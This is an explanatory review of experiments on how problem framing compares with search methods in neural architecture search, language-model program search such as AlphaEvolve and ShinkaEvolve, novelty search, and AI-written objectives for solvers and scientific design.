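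Evolution thus closed about 60 percent of the gap that random search left. Wen and colleagues did better by training 172 random networks, fitting a model that predicts accuracy from architecture, and then training only the networks with the highest predictions. Their method needed about 220 networks to reach the accuracy that evolution reached after 5,000. These gains come from search alone, since the search space, the training recipe and the scores stayed the same, and they amount to about half a percentage point of accuracy.

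The gain over random search can be much larger in a space that people have curated less. White and colleagues describe the design of a space as a trade-off. A small space built from hand-picked decisions is easy to search but carries human bias, while a large one built from primitive operations may contain novel networks but takes longer to search. They cite studies in which random search does badly in large, diverse spaces.

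*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) reprints results from earlier work that show how much this varies. They cover seven unusual classification tasks, such as predicting the winner of a chess game from a position or counting the kinds of object in a tile of four photographs. The errors, averaged over the seven tasks, are as follows.

| Search space | Random search | Specialized search |
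|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 17.6% | 17.6% (PC-DARTS, a descendant of DARTS) |
| Bonsai-Net | 51.9% | 17.3% (Bonsai-Net's own pruning method) |
| einspace | 39.8% | 35.3% (regularized evolution) |

Budgets and training differed between methods, so small differences are not meaningful here, but the 35-point gap in the Bonsai-Net space is. A team using random search in that space can close nearly all of the gap by switching either to the DARTS space or to the better search method. Doing both gains nothing further. Framing and search can therefore substitute for each other here, whereas they reinforced each other in the worked example of the metal part, and the averaging rule would give each about half the credit.

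The third space, einspace, generates networks from a grammar of basic operations and is far broader than the other two. A single random draw from it averages 74.5 percent error, and 1,000 draws reduce this to 39.8 percent. Evolution with the same budget improves on random search by less than 5 points on average and does no better on four of the seven tasks. But when evolution starts from ResNet-18, a standard hand-designed network with 26.2 percent error, it reaches an average of 19.9 percent with half as many trials. Choosing this starting design, which is part of framing the problem, reduced error about three times as much as switching from random search to evolution.

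### Search spaces written by a language model

In all these experiments, people had defined the search space. Jeong and colleagues gave that job to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a system called AgentNAS. The model first proposes complete networks with training recipes and uses their scores to propose new ones, for up to 160 trials. It then keeps the overall layout of the best network, turns up to 20 of its parts into slots, and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each slot. A conventional algorithm, by default regularized evolution, uses up to 160 further trials to search for the best combination. AgentNAS beat all published results on 11 of 17 tasks, including those of networks that experts had designed for the task.

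On six of the tasks, Jeong and colleagues replaced evolution with random search in the same space. The table shows error in percent, except for Darcy Flow, where it shows relative error.

| Task | Model's best network | Then random search | Then evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical (distorted photographs) | 45.08 | 43.96 | 38.71 |
| NinaPro (gestures from muscle signals) | 8.35 | 7.28 | 8.04 |
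| Darcy Flow (a fluid equation) | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.0061 |
| Language (identifying a word's language) | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| CIFARTile (kinds of object in four photographs) | 11.20 | 11.28 | 8.48 |
| Chesseract (chess results) | 33.84 | 33.51 | 31.39 |

Each method scores higher on three tasks. Evolution's margins are larger, especially on Spherical, but every figure comes from a single run. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline ten times with evolution, results on Spherical, CIFARTile and Chesseract typically varied by 3 or 4 points. In those runs, the evolutionary stage improved on the model's best network by an average of 1 to 2 points on these three tasks, but added nothing on the other three.

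Changing the space had a much larger effect. With 160 draws in the model's space, random search reached errors of 0.46 percent on Language, 11.28 percent on CIFARTile and 33.51 percent on Chesseract, compared with 12.99, 69.10 and 38.54 percent with 1,000 draws in einspace. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the space matters more than the search algorithm, as the 2019 studies had found, although this time no person had designed the space.

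However, the comparison makes the space look better than it is, because a search had gone into making it. The model built the space around a network it had chosen after as many as 160 trials, and on CIFARTile and Chesseract that network was already about as good as anything random search found afterwards. The space frames the problem for the evolutionary stage, but within the whole system it is partly a product of search.

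The training recipes differed too. When Jeong and colleagues retrained their final networks with einspace's recipe, the error on CIFARTile rose from 8.48 to 17.99 percent, still less than half of einspace's best result of 37.24. They also had the model spend 160 trials tuning only the recipe for the first network it had proposed for each task. On CIFARTile this lowered the error from 69.64 to 57.23 percent, while changing network and recipe together lowered it to 11.20. The architecture mattered more than the recipe on five of the six tasks, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues had found, probably because nearly every network in the DARTS space is good, whereas a model that writes its own code can start with a very poor one.

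A machine-made search space can also be too narrow or defective. For Darcy Flow, every alternative that Sonnet wrote for the most important layers kept the same basic mechanism, so the search had no meaningful choice. Claude Opus 4.6 included a different mechanism, and the search selected it and improved the network. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, wrote defective modules for Language, and the search that followed raised the error from 2.44 to 52.88 percent.

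*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, by Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), observes that the designs language models propose tend to follow a narrow set of patterns from their training data. The paper's system extracts reusable modules from existing source code. An algorithm plans the main changes, favouring diversity, and the language model fills in the details. The resulting search space is wider than a hand-designed one, but its modules come from the code available to the system.

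*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares a fixed space with an open one for a related task, tuning the settings of a training program. In the fixed space, classical algorithms consistently beat language-model agents, largely because avoiding settings that ran out of memory mattered more than trying varied ones. Letting the agents leave that space by rewriting the program's code did not make up for the lack of a systematic search. It narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models in early 2026. The best results came from a hybrid in which a language model proposes some of the trials and a classical algorithm proposes the rest, and a very small language model was enough.

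People still supplied much of the framing in AgentNAS. They chose the tasks and the measures of success, and they designed the scheme of slots after a preliminary version had produced about 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to search. They also withheld the subject of the seven unusual tasks, as that benchmark's rules require, so the model received the data without a description of what it meant. Jeong and colleagues then reran four of these tasks with the description included. The error fell from 2.42 to 0.88 percent on a task that involves adding three handwritten digits, and from 3.53 to 1.03 percent on one that involves multiplying them. It barely changed for identifying authors and rose by about four percentage points for chess, the only subject the model had identified without a description.

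## Experiments with language models that search for programs

In program search, people define the problem and the test, and a language model writes candidate programs. Systems such as AlphaEvolve also use complex procedures for storing, choosing and combining earlier programs. Since 2025, several groups have compared these procedures with much simpler ones, or kept them and changed how the problem was framed.

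### What people write and what the systems do

A user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program as well as an evaluator. The program must run, but according to Novikov and colleagues it can be very crude, such as a function that always returns the same number. Users can also put equations, code or whole research articles into the prompt. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, lists expert instructions, a code example and an evaluator as what the programmer provides.

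The language model that revises earlier programs is either the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash or the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro. Each edit specifies a passage in the parent program and the text that replaces it. The evaluator can test the new program on easy cases first and move on to harder ones only if the program does well. The database maintains separate populations, called islands, and keeps different kinds of programs so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest.

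AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, could change only one function of up to 10 or 20 lines, and people wrote the rest of the program. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines, which leaves more of the program to the search.

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, aims to succeed with fewer tries. It picks a parent with a probability proportional to

σ(λ(F − F₀)) × 1/(1 + N),

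where F is the program's score, F₀ is the median score on its island, N is the number of offspring it already has, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant λ sets how strongly the score counts. A program with a median score and no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, while a much better program with four offspring gets at most 0.2. The system therefore picks the untried program at least two and a half times as often.

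The language model then edits the parent, rewrites it or combines it with another program. If the result looks nearly identical to an existing program, a second model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system discards the result if it isn't. ShinkaEvolve also sends more requests to the language models that have produced the largest improvements, and it periodically updates the prompt with a summary of what has worked. People still have to write the objective and the evaluator, which *ShinkaEvolve* lists as a limitation.

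Both teams tested their systems without evolution. Novikov and colleagues showed the model the same starting program every time, and results became significantly worse on matrix multiplication and on a sphere-packing problem. In ShinkaEvolve's test on the 26 circles, a similar procedure that ignored all earlier results did worst.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two very simple baselines. *Independent sampling* sends the same prompt to a language model up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. *Sequential sampling* requests 20 programs per generation for ten generations, then starts afresh. After the first generation, the prompt also includes three randomly chosen working programs and their scores. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs when it builds a prompt.

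They chose nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method $20 per problem for calls to Gemini 2.5 models. All methods received the same minimal prompts, and each program could run for up to five minutes. The AlphaEvolve column in the table shows its published results, which it achieved with an unknown but probably much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
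|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
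| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and lost on five, while sequential sampling won on four and lost on three. On the other two problems, all three methods reached the same value. Since Gideoni and colleagues could run ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, the fairest reading is that sequential sampling is about as good as ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling is slightly worse. Both sampling methods were faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

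OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, did worse on average than all three on the six problems it completed, although it used different language models. Its circles had a total radius of 2.541, the same as in the hand-made grid.

In these experiments, the outer loop that stores and selects programs added little. That doesn't show that search is unimportant, because even in independent sampling a strong language model proposes every program, and each program can run its own optimizer for five minutes. The evidence that the language model matters is clearer. When Novikov and colleagues limited AlphaEvolve to a small model, its results on matrix multiplication were significantly worse.

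### Reformulating the uncertainty inequality

All the methods reached 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, so Gideoni and colleagues tried reformulating the problem. The inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. A(f) is the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For even functions that meet a condition at zero, the product A(f) × A(f̂) cannot fall below some constant C. Nobody knows the largest possible C, but every suitable function gives an upper limit on it, so the aim is to find a function that makes the product as low as possible.

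The usual formulation builds the function from Hermite polynomials, a standard family in which Hₙ has degree n:

f(x) = [α₀H₀(√(2π)x) + α₁H₄(√(2π)x) + α₂H₈(√(2π)x) + …] × e^(−πx²).

A function of this form equals its own Fourier transform, so its product is A(f) squared. People decide how many coefficients (α₀, α₁ and so on) to use, and the search only has to choose their values.

In 2017, the mathematicians Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger used four coefficients and obtained a limit of 0.3523. Novikov and colleagues kept that formulation, and AlphaEvolve lowered the limit to 0.3521. The search was small because only two quantities affect the result. The function has to be zero at x = 0, which fixes one of the four coefficients, and multiplying the whole function by a positive number doesn't change where it is negative, which removes another.

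Gideoni and colleagues increased the number of coefficients from four to eight, which raised the highest polynomial from H₁₂ to H₂₈. In the usual convention, the leading coefficient of Hₙ is 2ⁿ, which is 4,096 for H₁₂ but about 268 million for H₂₈. Such large numbers make the computation unstable, so the researchers divided each polynomial by 2ⁿ. This rescaling doesn't change which functions the formula can express, but the four extra coefficients add many new functions, and setting them to zero gives the old ones. Under the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget.

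The limit fell by 0.0041. Program search under the old formulation contributed 0.0002 of this (about 5 percent), and the reformulation contributed the other 0.0039 (about 95 percent). Because of rounding alone, the search's share could be anywhere from 2 to 7 percent.

This split depends on the order in which the two improvements are counted, here program search first and the reformulation second. Nobody has reported results for the opposite order, which would require running the numerical method from 2017 with eight rescaled coefficients. If that method had also reached 0.3482, the entire gain would be credited to the reformulation when it is counted first, and averaging the two orders would attribute about 98 percent of the gain to framing. If the method had made no progress in the larger space, the average would be only about 48 percent.

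The 95 percent figure can't be generalized to all program search, because Gideoni and colleagues picked a problem whose formulation they could improve, and its unusually small search space left little for a better search to find. The new formulation also doesn't produce a bound by itself, since something still has to choose the coefficients. Gideoni's group notes that Georgiev and colleagues also found that a good formulation can determine whether a search improves a bound or gets stuck.

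### Narrowing the search space on purpose

Gideoni and colleagues also made three of the problems harder by restricting their search spaces. One restriction was the limit of 0.1 on the radius of the circles. For the other two problems, where a solution is a step function (a graph made of flat segments), they allowed only ten steps instead of any number. Together with the main results, these experiments cover all four combinations of a poor or good framing with a weaker or stronger search. The last column applies the averaging rule to these combinations, taking independent sampling as the weaker search.

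| Problem | Narrow space, independent sampling | Narrow space, ShinkaEvolve | Full space, independent sampling | Full space, ShinkaEvolve | Framing's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.514 | 2.514 | 2.632 | 2.636 | about 98% |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.3824 | 0.3824 | 0.3811 | 0.3810 | about 96% |
| Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.8739 | 0.8955 | about 60% |

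On the second autocorrelation inequality, independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve performed almost equally well when limited to ten steps. Removing the limit improved independent sampling by 0.007 and ShinkaEvolve by 0.028, which put ShinkaEvolve well ahead. A good search method can have a larger advantage in a larger space, as in the experiments on neural architectures.

The shares for framing are high partly because the narrow framings are deliberately bad. No competent mathematician would limit the radius to 0.1 when the best known packings contain circles with radii of about 0.13. The experiment also does not show how often people set such limits by accident.

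### Problems where AlphaEvolve stayed ahead

AlphaEvolve's published results beat both baselines on five of the nine problems. The largest gap was on the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The best of the $20 runs found 438.

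A difference in spending may explain part of this gap, since nobody outside Google DeepMind knows what the AlphaEvolve run cost. Gideoni and colleagues think their findings probably hold for much larger budgets. They cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple procedure was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment, though the task there was finding formal proofs, not arranging spheres.

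The set-up may explain another part. On many of their mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues had each new program improve on the best construction so far. The final result could then come from a chain of programs, with large gains early on and fine adjustments later. Gideoni and colleagues observe that language models tend to build an arrangement of spheres from scratch, at least in their first answer. This is a difference in framing, because people chose to pass constructions from one program to the next. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao also advised Novikov and colleagues on how to formulate most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries.

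Still, the search itself probably matters on this problem. Kissing numbers were one of two tasks on which Novikov and colleagues compared their full system with a version without evolution. With the same budget, the full system did significantly better, averaged over three runs. Their experiment and the $20 comparison are compatible if evolution helps mainly on problems that require a long series of improvements.

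*CodeEvolve* also gives some evidence that the details of the search system matter. Its system beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched budgets.

### Revising programs after feedback

Practical programming tasks show more clearly which kind of search helps. On ten competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 24 hours on one graphics processor. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a program-search system designed for such competitions, on six of the ten, while independent sampling beat it on only two. First drafts of programs almost never ran without errors, so both sampling methods needed an extra step in which the language model read the error messages and repaired its program.

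They also ran ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contests whose entrants write heuristics for hard optimization tasks such as route planning. Each method produced 50 programs per problem, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten.

In November 2026, Xu, Han and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison on all 40 ALE-Bench problems in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*. Each search could use up to 600,000 tokens (the units of text that language models read and write) per problem, including all auxiliary calls. The searches started from the problem statement alone, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran three times. Xu and colleagues published their predictions for the main comparison in advance.

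| Search | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted by Xu and colleagues | 27 | 1402 |
| Best of many independent programs | 96 | 1426 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 |

In the first two rows, ShinkaEvolve did no better than independent sampling, which is consistent with Gideoni and colleagues' results. But independent refinement beat both by more than 130 points. It makes a series of short attempts, in each of which the language model writes a program, is given the program's scores and errors on a few public test cases, and revises it up to five times. FlashEvolve adds rules for building on the best program so far, abandoning stalled attempts and restarting with a different algorithm, but these brought no measurable gain.

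ShinkaEvolve's prompts include several earlier programs, so each new program uses many tokens. That only partly explains its lower score, because with twice the tokens it tested more programs than FlashEvolve and still scored 108 points lower. Given the same framing and language model, the choice of search therefore made a considerable difference, and the successful search was simple.

FlashEvolve's lead over independent sampling is less certain than its lead over ShinkaEvolve. Xu and colleagues developed FlashEvolve on ten of the 40 problems. Its lead over independent sampling was 260 points on those ten and only 67 on the other 30, a difference that could be due to chance. On ten contests held after the language model's training data ended, FlashEvolve was again well ahead of ShinkaEvolve but only slightly ahead of independent sampling.

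The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the search method. Under a more lenient scoring rule, independent sampling scored 1431 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1578 with GPT-5.2 and 1843 with Gemini 3 Flash. The gap between the best and worst search methods shrank from 233 points with Claude to 176 with GPT-5.2 and 42 with Gemini. The search method may matter less with a stronger model, but three models tested in separate batches are too few to establish a trend.

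### When the evaluator is noisy

A good search can also pick a poor design if the evaluator's scores are unreliable. Gideoni and colleagues demonstrated this with agent scaffolds, programs that make several calls to a language model to answer one question. A scaffold might request several solutions and a critique of each, then combine them. The searches designed scaffolds for AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions per set. Each scaffold could make up to ten calls per question.

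ShinkaEvolve tested about 60 scaffolds, independent sampling tested 50, and ADAS, an earlier system for designing scaffolds, tested up to 90. Each score came from three runs of the 30 questions in the 2024 competition. When Gideoni and colleagues tried the winners on the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for every search, but by only about 5 points for majority voting, a hand-written scaffold that asks the question several times and takes the most common answer. Majority voting also beat all the automatically designed scaffolds on the new questions, although *ShinkaEvolve* had reported that its scaffold outperformed it.

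A rough calculation shows how noise can produce such a fall. According to Gideoni and colleagues, it takes more than 60 repetitions to reduce the standard deviation of a typical score to half a percentage point, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three repetitions. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the highest score would be about 5 points above their true accuracy by luck. The 2025 questions may also be harder, as the 5-point fall for majority voting suggests. Together these effects would account for a fall of about 10 points.

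When Gideoni and colleagues tested the winning scaffolds ten times instead of three, the scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve and from independent sampling performed indistinguishably. Changing the evaluator helped more than changing the search. When the evaluator retested only the most promising scaffolds with more repetitions, independent sampling selected one that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

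### Hints

Hints in the prompt can make one search look better than another. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the circle puzzle three times with its default prompt, which contains expert advice, and three times with a minimal prompt. It found its best known packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it. With so few runs, this is weak evidence. If the advice had no effect and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, there would be a one in five chance that all three runs with the advice succeeded.

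The same advice made the baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that somebody wrote the prompt after seeing ShinkaEvolve's mistakes, so the advice corrects errors that other methods don't make and may be a distraction when used with them. A different kind of help worked in an earlier version of the experiment, where independent sampling with 1,000 samples matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing after they gave it a function that calculates the best radii exactly for given centres.

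In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that hints can help or harm depending on the task and the timing. They applied OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a third system, GEPA, to ten problems in computer systems. One task was to spread the parts of a large language model, known as experts, evenly over many processors. With a general prompt, progress stopped after 12 rounds, and a hint about proportional allocation then raised the score by 28 percent. Another task was to send data cheaply to several cloud regions. Progress stopped after eight rounds, and a hint to let destinations share part of the route then raised the score by 48 percent. Runs that continued with the general prompts made no further progress.

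The hint for the first task led the model to Hamilton's method, an 18th-century rule for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states. Elsewhere in the paper, Cheng and colleagues present the method as an example of how these systems find connections between fields that a human specialist might overlook, although in the hint experiment, at least, a person had first pointed the model in that direction.

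On a third task, ordering database transactions to avoid conflicts, a hint about processing them in batches led the search towards worse designs. Without the hint, OpenEvolve found a policy that was 30 percent faster. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting without hints about the solution and adding them only when progress stops. This is sensible, but it makes credit harder to divide between people and the search, because people who write a hint after a search stalls are drawing on what it revealed.

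### Starting programs

The choice of starting program involves a similar trade-off. One task in *Let the Barbarians In* was to reorder a table's rows and columns so that a language model could process it with less repeated work. When Cheng and colleagues started from a very simple program, the search stagnated and never produced a program that reordered the columns within individual rows. When they started from the best published method, the search produced a version of that method that gave similar results and ran three times as fast.

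On a task about running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take away at any moment, starting the search from the best published policy led to a worse final design than starting from a simple greedy policy, because the search stayed too close to the published one. *ShinkaEvolve* describes the same problem on ALE-Bench. Starting from another AI agent's best programs, the system improved scores by an average of 2.3 percent, mostly by changing details while leaving the original algorithm largely intact.

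Cheng and colleagues got better results when they started the search from several different programs instead of one. On the table-reordering task, runs in which every island began with the best published method never scored above 0.74. When the islands began with different programs, some basic and some more advanced, one island reached 0.7755. The researchers suggest using three to five such programs and note that a coding assistant can write them, so a person need not supply even this part of the framing.

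## Experiments that change the objective, including objectives written by AI

Most of the experiments described so far kept the objective fixed and changed the search procedure, the search space or the prompt. Some studies instead keep the search procedure and change the objective. The older ones remove the objective entirely. Those from 2025 and 2026 let language models write the objective, which tests whether this part of the framing has to come from people.

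### Searching without a goal

Suppose an evolutionary algorithm has to find a controller that steers a simulated robot through a maze. An obvious objective is to end up as close to the exit as possible. But if a dead end lies right beside the exit, controllers that drive into it score well, and the population gets stuck there. *Novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested on such mazes in a paper of 2011, ignores the exit. It scores a controller by how much its behaviour differs from that of other controllers:

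novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k,

where d₁ to dₖ are the distances from the robot's final position to the k nearest final positions on record. Once several robots have stopped in the dead end, stopping there earns almost nothing, so the search spreads through the rest of the maze. According to Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, novelty search solved deceptive mazes more often and more quickly than an equivalent search aimed at the exit, and it found smaller neural networks.

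People shaped this search too, because novelty search replaces one measure that people chose with another. They described a robot's behaviour by its final position, so a robot counted as new if it ended in a new part of the maze. If they had recorded average speed instead, the search would have collected robots that drive at different speeds, and perhaps none that found the exit.

Woolley and Stanley ran an experiment on pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed images. A small network of mathematical functions draws each picture by computing a grey level for every point. Visitors pick the pictures they like from a set of 15, the site produces variations of them, and other visitors can continue from any published result. Some visitors bred pictures resembling a butterfly or a skull, although the site as a whole had no goal.

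The experiment used six of these pictures as targets for the same algorithm, with the same way of describing pictures. A formula that measured similarity to the target replaced the visitors' choices. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures each.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
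| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | none |

The skull's line of descent took 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 in total. Each failed run went through about 4.5 million. Even the successful runs for the two easiest targets needed three to five times as many functions and connections as the originals.

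The ancestors of the skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors kept them because they were attractive, but a search for a skull discards them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity would only make this worse, because it would penalize the ancestors more heavily. The measure they used worked tolerably well. When they supplied the right network structure for the simplest target and evolved only the connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

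The comparison is weaker evidence against using objectives than it looks. Picbreeder's visitors only had to produce something worth keeping, and the researchers picked the skull as a target afterwards. Woolley and Stanley note that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. An engineer who needs a bracket for a particular load has to meet a target set in advance, and selecting interesting shapes may never produce a bracket that meets it. The visitors also made every selection themselves, so human judgement took the place of an objective in each generation. The experiment does show that an accurate description of the goal can be a bad guide to the search, which was also Toffoli's point about evolving a camera.

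### One search engine, six objectives

A more recent experiment tests how different objectives affect the same engine. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had a language model design solvers for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. A 3-SAT problem has N variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". The solver has to find values that meet every condition. Each problem in the experiment had 4.3 conditions per variable and was built so that a hidden solution met every condition.

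The starting solver turns the variables into continuous quantities that change over time according to a set of equations. Extra quantities track the conditions that are hard to satisfy. The language model, GPT-5.2, rewrites the equations. The engine then tests each new solver on larger and larger problems, and a separate routine occasionally tunes the numerical settings.

A good objective for this task is hard to write because a solver that is fast with 100 variables may stall with 1,000, and testing every candidate on large problems takes too much computation. To compare objectives fairly, Zhang and colleagues used a separate measure called reach. A solver's reach is the largest tested size at which it solves more than half of 100 problems within a fixed number of steps. Each tested size is about 1.4 times the one before, so reach can only rise from its starting value of 453 to 640, 905,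 1,280, 1,810 or 2,560.

| Objective | Reach after 56 new designs | Final reach | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert formula, run 1 | 1,280 | 2,560 | 166 |
| Expert formula, run 2 | 640 | 640 | 166 |
| Vote among AI-written objectives, with AI review | 905 | 1,280 | 166 |
| Vote without AI review | 905 | 905 | 166 |
| One score written by a language model | 905 | 905 | 62 |
| Share of problems solved at N = 320 | 453 | 453 | 62 |
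| Average-log score, run 1 | 453 | 453 | 62 |
| Average-log score, run 2 | 453 | 453 | 57 |

The expert formula fits curves to a solver's results on smaller problems and predicts how many steps the solver would need for 2,000 variables. The two objectives in the last three rows produced no progress. One counts solved problems with 320 variables, a size the starting solver could already manage, so little improvement was left to reward. The other can favour solvers with a low reach. Zhang and colleagues chose both because earlier results had shown these faults, so they are deliberately bad framings, like the limit on the circles' radii.

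The two runs with the expert formula had the same engine, starting solver and objective, yet one ended with twice the reach of the vote and the other with half, a fourfold difference. A study with only one of these runs would have favored either the expert formula or the vote, depending on the run. On the scale of the test schedule, the two expert runs average exactly 1,280, the same as the vote. After 56 designs they average 905, the same as both versions of the vote and the single AI-written score. These figures give no reason to prefer the expert's objective to the AI-written ones, or the reverse.

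They can't rule out a large difference either. The two expert runs ended one and five steps above the starting point, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.8 steps. If that is right and the other objectives vary as much, measuring the difference between two objectives with a standard error of half a step would take 64 runs of each. Two runs give only a rough idea of the spread, so the number needed could be much smaller or larger, but it is certainly more than one. The same problem affects any share of credit calculated from single runs, including several in the previous two sections.

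### How the vote works

The vote combines 42 objectives, one written by a person and the rest by the language model over the course of the original search. Each objective ranks all the solvers. For any two objectives, the engine compares their rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of solvers that both put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The weight of an objective is then proportional to

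max(median τ with the other objectives, 0) × 0.9^age,

where age counts the rounds since the objective was written. A solver's final score is the weighted average of its ranks.

Suppose three objectives rank the solvers P, Q, R and a fourth ranks them R, Q, P. Each of the first three has τ values of 1, 1 and −1 with the other three, so its median is 1. The fourth has a median of −1 and loses its vote. This helps if the fourth objective is faulty but does harm if it is the only sound one.

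The original search contains a case where the vote helped. The expert formula ranked one solver second out of 414 because its few results happened to lie on a very favourable curve, although nobody had tested it on more than 320 variables. A solver that had handled 1,810 variables ranked sixth. The vote moved the second-ranked solver down to 172nd.

But the voting objectives are not independent, since one language model wrote nearly all of them. A group of 23 objectives that closely agree holds 74 percent of the weight. As a safeguard, another program running on the same model periodically reviews the objectives and adjusts their weights. After its adjustments, the group's share was 90 percent.

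The best solver from the vote needed a median of about 655,000 steps on new problems with 2,560 variables. The starting solver, with freshly tuned settings, had solved fewer than half of them after 25 million steps, so the median improved more than 38-fold. The best solver from the expert formula needed 497,000 steps, a further 1.3-fold improvement. Once the objective was reasonable, searching under it improved the solver far more than switching to the other reasonable objective did.

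The choice of test problems also mattered. On problems of similar difficulty without a hidden solution, Zhang and colleagues found no gain in reach. At 640 variables, the new solver took about 124,000 steps, compared with 71,000 for the tuned starting solver. On an easier set, the new solver was again about three times as fast. Every objective in the experiment, whoever wrote it, drew its data from a single family of problems that people had selected.

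### An outer loop that writes objectives

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, use AI-written objectives to design antibiotics, proteins, DNA sequences, materials and chemical plants. Their system, SAGA, has two loops. The inner loop is an ordinary search for candidates that score well on the current objectives. In the outer loop, language-model agents inspect the best candidates and report what is wrong with them. The agents then propose new objectives or weights and write the code that computes the scores, and the inner loop runs again.

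Scientists can take part at three levels. In co-pilot mode they can revise both the analysis of the candidates and the proposed objectives. In semi-pilot mode they comment only on the analysis. In autopilot mode nobody intervenes once the system has started.

The antibiotic task began with objectives such as high predicted activity against *E. coli* and low toxicity. In autopilot mode, the system found that molecules with higher predicted activity looked less like usable drugs, and that many of the top molecules contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. It therefore added a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug likeness.

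Du and colleagues compared SAGA with its inner loop alone, which kept the initial objectives. The inner loop raised predicted activity, but its molecules had much lower average drug-likeness. On a task to design permanent magnets without rare-earth elements, it maximized magnetization and minimized supply risk, but the resulting materials were not reasonably stable. In chemical engineering, a search whose only objective was to separate a liquid mixture into pure products added equipment that did not help the separation, because the objective did not include cost. SAGA's added objectives reduced the estimated capital cost while purity stayed high.

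SAGA had no access to the final evaluation measures while it ran. But many of them concern qualities that the initial objectives left out, so the inner loop alone was bound to do badly on those. The comparison would have been harder for SAGA if an expert had spent a day writing a fuller list of initial objectives. Another test gives better evidence that the new objectives are useful in themselves. Du and colleagues gave the new antibiotic objectives to REINVENT4, an established program for generating molecules, and its results improved too. That test changed only the framing and kept a conventional search the same.

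Removing the scientists made less difference than one might expect. In designing very hard materials, the autopilot mode, which ran without them, did about as well as the two modes with human help on all five measures. In designing DNA sequences to switch on genes only in liver cells, it matched those modes on selectivity and did better on diversity and stability. In the chemical plant task, individual scores varied more when people intervened less.

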